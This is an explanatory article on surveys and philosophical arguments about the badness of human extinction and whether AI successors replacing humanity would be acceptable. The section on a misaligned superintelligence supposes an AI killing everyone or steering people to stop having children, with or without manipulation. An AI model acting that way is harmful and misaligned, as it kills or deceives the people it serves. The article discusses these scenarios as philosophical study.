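# What the public thinks about human extinction and about AI successors replacing humanity

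## What surveys on extinction and AI successors ask

Human extinction means the end of the human species, with no survivors or descendants. Philosophers have argued for decades about how bad it would be, but psychologists began asking the general public only in the late 2010s. Researchers have since added questions about artificial intelligence, in part because some technologists, known as successionists, believe AI could rightly replace humanity.

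The best-known survey question on extinction gives the participant three outcomes:

- (A) There is no catastrophe.
- (B) A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- (C) A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

The participant ranks them from best to worst. Anyone who puts A at the top and C at the bottom then has to say which difference in badness is greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. Schubert, Caviola and Faber used this wording in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), and they dropped everyone who gave some other ranking before the second question. A percentage from this task is therefore a share of the people who gave the expected ranking. (Somebody who thinks the planet would be better off without us, and ranks C first, has no sensible way to answer the second part.)

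In outcome B, a near-extinction, most people die but enough survive for humanity to recover. A participant who picks the gap between B and C finds extinction "uniquely bad", a technical term meaning that the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Someone can pick the gap between A and B and still believe that extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

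### Parfit's comparison

The question comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit took it as obvious that each is worse than the one before. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent the rest of human history, which might have been very long. He predicted that most people would disagree and say the difference between peace and the first war was greater.

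Schubert and colleagues tested this psychological prediction, with three changes to Parfit's text. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because the pleasant associations of "peace" might sway people. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe because they saw no reason to specify the cause. This also removed the culprit, and people may judge a war partly by the guilt of whoever starts it. Finally, they lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make it more believable that humanity could recover, which alters what a participant has to believe in order to give Parfit's answer.

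### How much the lost future has to count

*Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (Schubert, 2018), a talk on the same experiments, explains the answers by how a person might weigh the badness of individual deaths and suffering against the badness of extinction itself and the loss of the future.

Let D be the harm of everyone dying, and let L be the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Suppose that harm grows in proportion to the number of dead, and that after B humanity recovers completely, so that B costs none of the future. The badness of the outcomes is then:

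- A: 0
- B: 0.8D
- C: D + L

The gap between A and B is 0.8D. The gap between B and C is (D + L) − 0.8D = 0.2D + L. Extinction is uniquely bad if the second gap is larger than the first, which is true when L exceeds 0.6D.

A participant can care a good deal about the future and still give the answer Parfit expected from most people. For someone who sets the harm of everyone dying at 100 and the loss of the future at 50, the gap between A and B is 80 and the gap between B and C is 70, so extinction does not come out as uniquely bad.

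With Parfit's numbers, the gap between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is 0.99D, and the gap between that war and one that kills everyone is 0.01D + L. The second gap is larger only if L exceeds 0.98D. If the smaller catastrophe kills a share p of humanity, the threshold is (2p − 1)D. The threshold is zero when p is 50%, so anyone who gives the future any positive value should then find extinction uniquely bad.

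This means two studies that used different percentages could get different results even if their participants had the same values. For example, suppose D is 100 and L is 70 for some person. In the 80% version the gaps are 80 and 90, so that person would judge extinction uniquely bad. In the 99% version the gaps are 99 and 71, so the same person would not. The 80% version is the harder test of Parfit's prediction, because if most people pick the gap between A and B there, they should be even more likely to pick it at 99%.

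Doubts about recovery also make a participant less likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. If a participant thinks humanity has only a probability r of recovering after B, then B also carries an expected loss of (1 − r)L, and extinction is uniquely bad only if (2r − 1)L exceeds (2p − 1)D. With 80% killed and a 90% chance of recovery, L has to be more than 0.75D. With 99% killed and the same chance of recovery, L has to be more than about 1.2D, and few people would think recovery as likely after a war that only 1% survived. If the participant puts the chance of recovery at one half or lower, no value of L is large enough, because the step from A to B then loses at least as much of the expected future as the step from B to C, and many more lives. Such a participant could value the future above everything else and still answer that the gap between A and B is greater.

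The account is a simplification, since people do not think in terms of D and L. It is useful mainly for showing how little we can learn from a single answer. The question records only which gap is greater, not by how much, so a participant whose L is barely over the threshold gives the same answer as Parfit, who thought the lost future was far worse than the deaths. L also covers several things a participant might value: the happiness of future people, science and art, or simply the fact that humanity goes on. A participant's L may be low because they expect a grim future, or because they expect a splendid one but see no loss in the absence of people who will never exist.

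### Five questions that are easy to confuse

Whether extinction is uniquely bad is only one of the things that surveys ask about.

Some surveys ask how likely extinction is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked for the percentage chance, from 0 to 100, that humanity goes extinct in the next 100 years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The quoted clause defines extinction, a word people use loosely. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* tested whether "go extinct" and "be wiped out" draw different answers. An estimate of likelihood doesn't show whether someone thinks the outcome would be good or bad. It also doesn't show how concerned they are, since people can worry about an unlikely event or be resigned to a likely one. In a poll on AI, the polling firm YouGov asked about likelihood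 and concern separately. It asked how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to end the human race, and put the follow-up about concern only to people who had not called it impossible.

In other surveys, people judge how bad extinction would be. Coleman and colleagues offered "good", "neither good nor bad" and "bad", and then a scale from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). Schubert and colleagues, in an earlier part of their study, offered only "bad" and "not bad". The three-option wording separates people who are indifferent to extinction from those who would welcome it, whereas both groups would choose "not bad" under the two-option wording.

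Neither wording compares extinction with anything, so neither can show whether it is uniquely bad. A seven-point scale is also limited because a participant may well give the top mark to a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, leaving no higher mark for one that kills everyone. Asking participants to choose between two gaps avoids this problem.

A fourth kind of question concerns money and priority. Coleman and colleagues asked what share of global income should go to reducing the risk of extinction, and had participants rank that aim among eight issues that included healthcare, poverty and car crashes. Answers to such questions depend on several beliefs. On expected value theory, which multiplies the chance of an outcome by how good or bad it is, two people who agree on how bad extinction would be should want very different budgets if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at one in a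 million. They should also differ if only one of them thinks nothing can be done about it. Even someone who gives the future no weight (L = 0) has an excellent reason to spend heavily on preventing extinction, because it would kill about eight billion people. The priority someone gives to preventing extinction is therefore poor evidence of whether they find it uniquely bad.

The last question is whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. In this outcome humanity ends, but AI successors remain, meaning an AI or a population of AIs that takes over humanity's place and future. The successors might make up for some of L if a participant values the future for its happiness or discoveries and believes AIs can be happy or discover things worth knowing. They make up for none of it if the participant wants humanity in particular to continue. Two people who give the same answer about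 extinction can therefore disagree completely about replacement.

### Violent and peaceful replacement

Replacement is violent if it kills people, and peaceful if humanity dwindles without killing, for instance because people have fewer children. If a question doesn't specify which kind it means, the answers are hard to interpret, because a participant who rejects a violent replacement may object only to the killing. In the peaceful case D shrinks towards zero, so anyone who still objects must object to something else, such as the absence of human beings from the future.

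Schubert and colleagues applied the same idea to extinction without AI. In one version of their task, the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of the world's population unable to have children but kills nobody. Much of the harm remains, because many people who want children could not have them, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it. Nobody consents to the sterility, either. A participant might likewise accept a peaceful replacement that people choose but reject one that happens to them, or the reverse.

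A replacement could be painless and still violent, for example if it began with a gas that killed everyone in their sleep. Coleman and colleagues note that extinction could be gradual or abrupt, painful or painless. They asked participants about extinction in general and then asked what they had been picturing, which is a sensible precaution with a question this general.

Survey questions also need to describe the successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes between people who want AI to inherit the world and people who want "posthumans" that are transformed versions of ourselves, such as human minds uploaded to computers. If uploaded people count as humanity's descendants, humanity would not be extinct in a world that contained only them. A survey item that mentions "digital beings" without describing them could mean either AI or uploaded people.

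Some polls cover related topics but not replacement. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a poll in which the firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success, including a world without work and a world run by superintelligent AI. People are still alive in these futures, so the poll doesn't measure whether respondents would find it acceptable for AIs to take over once no people are left. YouGov's item on AI ending the human race treats AI as a cause of extinction and leaves out what, if anything, comes afterwards.

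### Who answers, and which wording they see

Most of the experiments on extinction use convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to reach. Schubert and colleagues recruited their main British sample through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for pay. The sample had a mean age of about 37 and was only 35% women, so it was not a cross-section of Britain. Coleman and colleagues used Prolific for their American participants and a similar service, Lucid, for their Chinese ones. Open online polls rely even more on self-selection. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) invited anyone who came across the page to give their views on the future of AI, and people who accept such an invitation are likely to be interested in the topic already.

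A representative sample resembles the population it stands for. Pollsters obtain one by drawing people at random, giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, or both. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) describes a typical sample of 1,005 respondents from a panel recruited by probability methods, weighted to match American adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. If half of such a sample gives some answer, the share among all American adults probably lies between 46.5% and 53.5%. The margin covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by a confusing question or by respondents who had never thought about the matter and made up an answer on the spot.

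A randomised condition is a version of the survey assigned to a participant by chance. In the questionnaire in *Appendix B* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, each respondent was equally likely to be assigned to any of the experimental groups. Schubert and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to read about either a catastrophe that kills or one that sterilises. Because only chance sorts the participants, a difference between groups that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. This holds for the people in the study even if they are a convenience sample, but the percentage within any one group is a weaker guide to what the public would say.

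## Two views of why extinction is bad: the deaths or the lost future

Most philosophers agree that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible, but they disagree about whether it would be bad for any reason besides the deaths and suffering. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world once nobody is left. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the process harms people. On the further-loss view, it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards, above all the future.

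Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them. People who hold the two views disagree about why that should matter.

### The equivalence view

The view rests on two premises:

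- An outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists at some time.
- Nobody loses anything by never being born, because there is no such person to lose it.

If both are true, an empty future is bad for nobody, and extinction is bad only because of what happens to the people who go through it.

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave an early defence of these premises. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that we should promote happiness, had objected that it obliges us to have as many happy children as possible. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) replied that utilitarians want people to be as happy as possible if they exist, which doesn't imply that there should be more people.

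Narveson imagines that the king of a country called Fervia announces that the Fervians' general happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average goes up, but no Fervian is happier than before. A happy baby raises the average in the same way. Being born doesn't make the baby happier, since it was never less happy before, and nobody else is happier either (leaving aside the parents and others whom the baby might affect). Narveson later summed up the point as a commitment to "making people happy" and not to "making happy people".

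Narveson compares this with promising. We ought to keep our promises, but we have no duty to make as many as we can so that we have more to keep. He ends the paper by asking whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without, and he thinks it would not. We may prefer the one with people, but he regards that as a matter of taste.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends the premise about unborn people using a different moral theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person's grounds for rejecting a principle are the burdens it puts on them. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) sets out her argument before criticising it. If we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, that person never exists and so can't bear a burden or complain. Finneron-Burns still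 thinks that causing extinction would be wrong if, for instance, it cut short existing people's lives.

### A world that stops having children

The view is easiest to test with a case in which no one is killed. Suppose everyone on Earth freely decides not to have children, and the last generation lives out its natural lifespan.

Nobody in this story dies early or goes without a child they wanted. Some harm may remain, because the last people will grow old with nobody younger to grow food or nurse them. Narveson thought there might be a duty to have children only where the population would suffer unless it grew, which could apply here. An equivalence theorist therefore has to add either that machines do the work or that everybody foresees the hardship and accepts it. Consent may mean that nobody is wronged, but the hardship would still be bad for those who endure it. The choice to have no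 children also has to be unanimous. If one couple would like a child but holds back because the child would end its life alone, they go without a child they wanted because of everyone else's decision.

Given these stipulations, an equivalence theorist has nothing left to object to. Someone who still feels that something terrible has happened has a reason to reject one of the premises, unless they feel that way because they are picturing lonely old people, who are not part of the story.

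A harder problem for the equivalence view is that it may favour extinction. Narveson held that we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create a child we know would be miserable. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. A duty to prevent suffering is broken only if somebody suffers, so parents can break it by knowingly having a miserable child but not by having no child. The philosopher Nils Holtug, whose argument Mogensen discusses, argued that if the last people on Earth had children, some of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, that misery would count against having children, but the happiness of the other descendants wouldn't count in favour, so it would seem better to let humanity die out.

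Mogensen replies that this assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing adds up to a bad thing. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has reason to deny that. The numbers below represent how well each person's whole life goes, and a negative number means a life not worth living.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 5 | −1 | 5 |

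Q is P plus two lives worth living, so the asymmetry implies that P is not better than Q. R is plausibly better than Q, because Csaba gains four and Beom-seok loses only two. If P were better than R, it would also be better than Q, which it isn't. So P is not better than R, even though R contains a life that is not worth living. By the same reasoning, a next generation with some miserable members need not be worse than no next generation.

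The reply has a problem, because extra lives can cancel out good things too. Suppose Afryea could live alone at 5, or live at 6 alongside Beom-seok at 1. The second outcome seems better, since Afryea gains and Beom-seok has a life worth living. But it is worse than a third outcome in which both live at 5, which is more equal and has a higher total. The third outcome only adds a good life to the first, so according to the asymmetry it isn't better than the first. The second outcome is worse than the third, so it can't be better than the first either. Somebody who accepts the asymmetry may therefore find it hard to say that humanity's survival is better than its extinction, even if they can point to something else in its favour.

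### The further-loss view

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimates how much future life extinction could prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. That is more than a million future lives for every person alive today. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With such minds included, his lower bound is 10^54 years of experience.

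He makes three assumptions about value. A person's life usually has significant positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Narveson would reject the last assumption. Someone who grants all three has to accept that cutting the risk of losing this future by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. One can take this startling result as a reason to spend a great deal on prevention or to re-examine the assumptions.

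Some philosophers argue that we needn't be sure of these assumptions. If you think there is only a 1% chance that future happy lives matter in this way, 10^16 of them count as 10^14, which is still more than ten thousand times the present population. The argument works only if we should multiply an outcome's value by our confidence in the moral theory that gives it that value, and some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect our choices at all.

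The further-loss view can rest on human achievement instead of the number of happy people. Parfit described people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would find extinction very bad because the greatest achievements would come in future centuries. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes this passage and imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People go on living and having children, but without science, music or complex language. The people Parfit described should find this no better than extinction, whereas someone who values the sum of happiness might be fairly content with it if the survivors were cheerful.

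Equivalence theorists can also count the loss of some unfinished projects as part of what makes extinction bad. A researcher who has spent forty years on a cure wants others to finish it, and if extinction prevents that, one could say it has harmed the researcher. But equivalence theorists can't count the loss of a symphony that nobody alive has thought of.

### Whether possible people count

The main objection to Bostrom's version is that it gives weight to people who may never exist. Beard and Kaczmarek answer with an idea from Parfit's last paper, that coming into existence can be *good* for someone without being *better* for them. A happy life benefits the person who lives it, even though there is no earlier condition to compare it with. They argue that Finneron-Burns wrongly treats people as having an interest only in avoiding burdens, when they also have an interest in benefits. A person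 with a happy life would be glad of it and could object to a principle that would have prevented it.

Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that even Finneron-Burns would say we wrong a child by bringing it into a life of agony. That child has no earlier condition to compare with either, so the lack of one can't be what rules out benefiting someone by creating them. Narveson would answer that the child in agony exists and can complain, while the happy child we never had doesn't exist to complain. The disagreement is about whether a complaint has to come from someone who exists in the outcome we actually choose. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments don't force a contractualist to change sides.

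Finneron-Burns also argues that if possible people could object to not being created, even everyday activities would be wrong, because almost everything we do affects who comes into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that claims to existence can count for less than the claims of people who exist. This avoids that conclusion but leaves open how much less they count, which matters enormously when there are 10^16 possible people.

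When officials assess a road safety scheme, they count the lives it would save but not the descendants those people would have. The philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks extinction is bad because of the value of humanity itself, takes this as a sign that we treat additional lives as neutral. But if we were neutral only about good lives, we would still have to subtract the bad lives among those descendants, and nobody does that. Beard and Kaczmarek's explanation, that we have no idea how those lives will go, seems more likely. When we do know something, as with genetic screening to prevent disabilities, we routinely consider the well-being of future people.

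### Whether the future would be good

The other serious objection accepts that future lives count but questions whether they would be good. Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. Finneron-Burns describes a "Hell on Earth" in which a totalitarian world government or a ruined climate makes every human life wretched, and extinction could be a relief. Others point to the suffering humans cause animals. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and the philosopher Todd May has argued that the torment we inflict on animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable.

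Mogensen collects several answers. In a large international survey, 83.6% of people said they were very or quite happy, although critics suspect such reports overstate happiness. Two agricultural economists who studied broiler farms concluded that the birds' lives are short and dull but worth living, though many people dispute this. One could also hold that the best human lives contain goods so valuable that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. Finally, human extinction would not end suffering, because wild animals would still face predators, hunger and disease.

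None of this settles the question, which matters more because the future could be so large. Suppose a good future holds 10^16 good lives and a bad one holds as many equally bad lives. With a 51% chance of the good future, the expected balance is 2 × 10^14 good lives, about 25,000 times the present population. With a 49% chance, it is 2 × 10^14 bad lives. Two people who share all of Bostrom's assumptions about value could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether extinction would be bad, because they differ slightly on how likely a good future is.

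### Extinction by a misaligned superintelligence

People who expect the bad future belong to Torres's third group, the pro-extinctionists, who believe that Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist. In *If artificial superintelligence were to cause our extinction, would that be so bad?* (2025), Torres applies all three positions to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In one scenario, the AI is misaligned (its goals conflict with ours) and kills everyone.

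Torres concludes that nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, would call the mass murder of everyone on Earth extremely bad. An equivalence theorist would condemn the killing, and would judge how bad it was by how people died. A further-loss theorist would also object to the loss of the future, which would be just as great if the deaths were painless. A pro-extinctionist might welcome a world without people, but usually not the killing that produced it.

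These views disagree when extinction involves no killing. Suppose the AI honestly persuaded people to stop having children and looked after the last generation well. The equivalence theorist would not object, though they would if the AI had used manipulation. The pro-extinctionist would be pleased. The further-loss theorist would think almost all of the loss remained, unless AIs took humanity's place and their lives or discoveries counted towards the value of the future.

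In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to Torres, Vilaça (2026) grants that the overview may be a useful introduction but objects that Torres gives no clear criteria for treating these three positions as the main ones. One such criterion is whether a world without people would be worse than a world in which humanity goes on, better, or neither. Each position corresponds to one of those answers. The scheme is coarse because people in the further-loss group can disagree about what would be lost, and therefore about AI successors.

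### What each view predicts about the three outcomes

With a world population of eight billion, outcome B kills 6.4 billion people, and outcome C also kills the other 1.6 billion. An equivalence theorist should say that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, about four times as large if only deaths count. The survivors' grief and hunger make B even worse. Someone who expected the survivors to be miserable enough could even think C is better than B.

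The prediction is less certain for the version in which the catastrophe sterilises people. If 80% become sterile, the other 20% can still have children, who can later look after the old. If everyone becomes sterile, the last generation will have no younger people to look after them. Much of the hardship therefore comes from going from 80% to 100%, so an equivalence theorist might reasonably pick the gap between B and C.

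A further-loss theorist should pick the gap between B and C in both versions if humanity would recover from B and the lost future counts for enough. On the simple account of how people weigh the deaths against the future, it must count for more than 60% of the harm of everyone dying, or 4.8 billion deaths. If there are 10^16 lives to come, each needs to count for only about one two-millionth as much as the death of a person alive today. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimate and assumptions gives the future far more weight than that. Someone who mainly regrets the unfinished science, or who lets future people count only as a tie-breaker, may give it too little weight, and would then pick the gap between A and B despite holding a further-loss view.

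Pro-extinctionists who think the empty world would make up for the last 1.6 billion deaths would rank C above B and never reach the second question. Those who think it would make up for only some of those deaths would give the expected ranking and pick the gap between A and B. So in the version with killing, people who pick the gap between B and C are very unlikely to hold the equivalence view, but those who pick the other gap could hold any of the three views.

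## The view that humanity itself should continue

People who regret the future that extinction would destroy are usually thinking of happy lives or great achievements. Some also think humanity's continuation matters in itself. On this human-continuation view, a future with our descendants is better than one without them, even if both contain the same amount of well-being.

If humanity died out peacefully and a new species of person appeared on the empty Earth, equally numerous, happy and inventive, someone who holds the human-continuation view would still see a loss. They would need to explain why humans in particular should matter.

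### Williams on loyalty to one's species

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that we can care specially about human beings without believing that they have cosmic importance. People once believed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things, usually because God was concerned with them. Williams thinks this belief is dead or dying, and that some people wrongly respond to its loss by feeling that human life is insignificant in so large a universe. He argues that human life can't be insignificant from a cosmic point of view if no such point of view exists. In his view, things matter only from some creature's point of view, and so far ours is the only one we can consult.

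From that point of view, human beings matter a great deal. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Humans only need to be more important to us for us to act like this, and we needn't believe that they are more important in absolute terms.

Critics reply that rationality or self-awareness is what should count, and that humans matter because most have these qualities. Williams asks why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, we also value human beings, so the qualities have no stronger claim to count. If they count because the universe is simply better for containing rational creatures, the critics are relying on the cosmic point of view again.

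Williams tests the idea with a story about aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters act out of loyalty to their species, and Williams thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. He then supposes that the aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe would be better off without us. People committed to judging everything by principles they share with the aliens might have to agree. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is whose side you are on.

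Williams's argument gives us permission to side with humanity, but no duty to. He can't show that someone who feels no loyalty to the species is making a mistake. His argument also does not support the full human-continuation view, because the resisters are defending people who already exist. If humanity dwindles because people choose to have fewer children, nobody is under attack, and a person loyal to humanity might think we should respect those choices. Loyalty gives a reason to object only if it extends to the species across generations, just as a Basque might hope there will still be Basques in three hundred years.

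### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer and other critics call a preference for one's own species speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams thinks the analogy fails. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, few thought it was enough to say "he's black" or "she's a woman". They falsely claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. In his view, "it's a human being" is a reason by itself and doesn't depend on a false claim.

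The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies to Williams that this difference is an accident of history, because a racist could drop the bad science and appeal to race alone. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answering that Williams was describing how prejudices have actually worked and admitted that the difference doesn't prove the human preference innocent. This is fair to Williams, but a racist who appeals to race alone could still make an argument of the same form as his.

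Williams also points out that oppressed people can demand a justification, whereas other animals never will, and that the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This may be a good point about cattle, but it doesn't justify favoring humans over an AI that can argue its own case.

Savulescu also objects that a species is an arbitrary group, since whether two animals can interbreed or have similar chromosomes seems to have no moral importance. He imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and takes this to show that we don't really value species. Grau answers that we use "human being" in the everyday sense, to mean the kind of creature that we are and live among, rather than in the biologist's sense, so the silicon people would count.

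This is a good answer, but it makes it harder to exclude machines. If our silicon neighbours are human because of how they live, uploaded minds might be human too, and perhaps so might some AIs that grow up in human society. Supporters of the view can accept this, or they can define humanity by biology and again be accused of drawing an arbitrary line.

Williams distrusts the impartial standpoint from which species seems not to matter. He argues that an observer who really took on all the suffering in the world would want to annihilate the planet. Singer objects that an impartial observer would take on the happiness as well, and that only an extreme pessimist would then expect the observer to want this. Grau doubts that the happiness would much console any sane being who felt so much pain. But whether an observer could bear the pain is a separate question from whether the world contains more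 bad than good, so Singer seems to have the stronger argument.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own, but we may have a trick that would defeat them. Alexander bets that even Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want us to use it. It would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out the Native Americans, and the human defenders seem to be in the same position.

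The story is persuasive partly because the aliens are murderers. Alexander says we may resist them because we have rights to life, liberty and property, which don't depend on species. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't use force. Savulescu also thinks people may resist a superior being who tries to kill them to make a better world, partly on grounds of self-interest. Neither explanation depends on the idea that humanity should continue. A better test would involve aliens who harm nobody, wait in orbit while humans have fewer and fewer children, and land after the last human has died. This test is better because rights and self-interest give us no reason to object to those aliens.

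### Scheffler's infertile world

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care whether anyone comes after us. He thinks much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody did. He makes this argument in *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, where "afterlife" means only that other people go on living after one's own death.

Scheffler borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which there have been no recorded births for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still expect a normal lifespan, so nobody has to fear that their loved ones will die early. Scheffler nevertheless expects widespread apathy and despair. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

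Some activities would clearly lose much of their point if humanity had no future. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of its value lies in the patients it would save after that. Novelists write for readers, and people who keep up a tradition want somebody to inherit it. Scheffler suggests more tentatively that even literature, good food and sex might lose some of their appeal, because we may think of a good life as one with a place in an ongoing human history. He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain and for friendship. Moves within a game, such as putting a hotel on a square in Monopoly, would matter as much as before because they only ever mattered within the game.

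Scheffler then compares the infertile world with ordinary death. Everyone now alive will die before long, and world leaders do not treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that no one new is born, yet everyone would regard this as a catastrophe. He concludes that in some respects the existence of unborn strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

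The last generation's despair might come from dread of a lonely old age, but Scheffler finds it incredible that people would be calm about the end if robots looked after them. It might also come from shock, since the people in the novel grew up expecting humanity to go on. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last would be any more confident that their activities were worthwhile. Both replies rest on his own sense of how people would react. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, was sceptical because he thought that whatever we value for its own sake might keep its appeal even if humanity had no future.

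Someone who holds the equivalence view could accept the conjecture. If the last people lose their sense of purpose, this harms people who exist, so it is part of what makes the process of going extinct bad. But Scheffler also imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to restore the future generations or to give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in those generations. Either would bring back people's enthusiasm, but he expects them to think the drug much worse. If he is right, they care about whether there will be future people, not only about their own state of mind. He admits that they could still be mistaken, since some intellectual work, for example, might be just as valuable in the infertile world even if everyone lost interest in it.

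Scheffler also asks whether the future people have to be human. He thinks a new species of person might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species. The consolation would presumably vary from project to project, since an AI could finish a mathematician's proof but would have no use for a cure for cancer.

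The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that people who judge outcomes impersonally, by their consequences, have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues as people with the attitudes Scheffler describes. Merely hoping that humanity will survive is therefore poor evidence that someone holds the human-continuation view.

Nobody seems to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly. The closest experiments concern belief in an immortal soul, which is relevant because Scheffler was writing about people who, like him, expect no life after death. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, firm believers in the soul were less likely to agree with an article about the end of the world after a questionnaire had made them think about symbolic immortality, the idea that we live on through our children or our work. That experiment had only 80 participants, and it measured agreement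 with an article, not whether people lose interest in their projects.

### Artificial heirs as a last resort

Scheffler finds it implausible that human existence has so much impersonal value that every future with humans is better than every future without them. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) are more sympathetic to impersonal value. In *Human Extinction and AI*, they hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that human extinction would be a loss for the universe. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that, if we are alone in the universe, the end of life on Earth might be the end of all value. Williams would presumably have seen this as another relic of the cosmic point of view.

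Despite the value they place on humans, Lavazza and Vilaça would consider artificial successors in an emergency. They imagine that climate change has become irreversible and nobody can move to another planet. Humanity could then build humanoid robots that copy the memories, manners and tastes of particular people, as a robot learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The robots probably wouldn't be conscious, so they would preserve only part of the value of a human world, but extinction without successors would destroy much more of it. The robots could add to our knowledge, treat one another well and perhaps restart life from chemicals, in the hope that conscious beings like us would eventually evolve.

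Lavazza and Vilaça value humans for qualities that a machine might also have, so a conscious and rational AI could in principle preserve all of that value. They regard conscious successors as far beyond present technology, and think we should first try to avoid extinction. But if engineers could build conscious successors who were also kinder and more just than us, it is unclear why replacement should wait for an emergency. By contrast, Williams describes a loyalty to human beings that persists even when somebody else has better qualities.

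### A long future or a crowded one

Ordinary people seem to have both kinds of attitude. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) studied why people value animals less than humans. Many participants thought that members of every species should put their own species first, which is close to Williams's position. Some also thought that humans were superior in an absolute sense. If AIs counted as a species, someone with the first attitude could side with humans while thinking that AIs were entitled to favour AIs. But these studies were about animals, and a preference for humans over animals doesn't show that people want humanity to last.

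Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster, addressed that question more directly. They had people compare two kinds of future, such as these:

| Future | People alive at a time | Duration | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and narrow | 1 million | 300,000 years | 300 billion |
| Short and wide | 1 billion | 300 years | 300 billion |

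A person-year is one year of one person's life, so the total is the population multiplied by the duration. If everyone lives to 75, each future contains four billion lives. The researchers also held happiness constant, so someone who cares only about total well-being should have no preference. But participants preferred the longer future with the smaller population. Something other than the total must have mattered to them, probably how long humanity lasts.

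People who value achievement might also choose the longer future without caring about duration in itself, because a civilisation that lasts 300,000 years has more time to develop its science and art. Others might choose it because they pictured a violent end, which would kill a billion people in the short future but only a million in the long one. The equal totals of happiness should already account for this suffering, but participants may not have thought of it that way.

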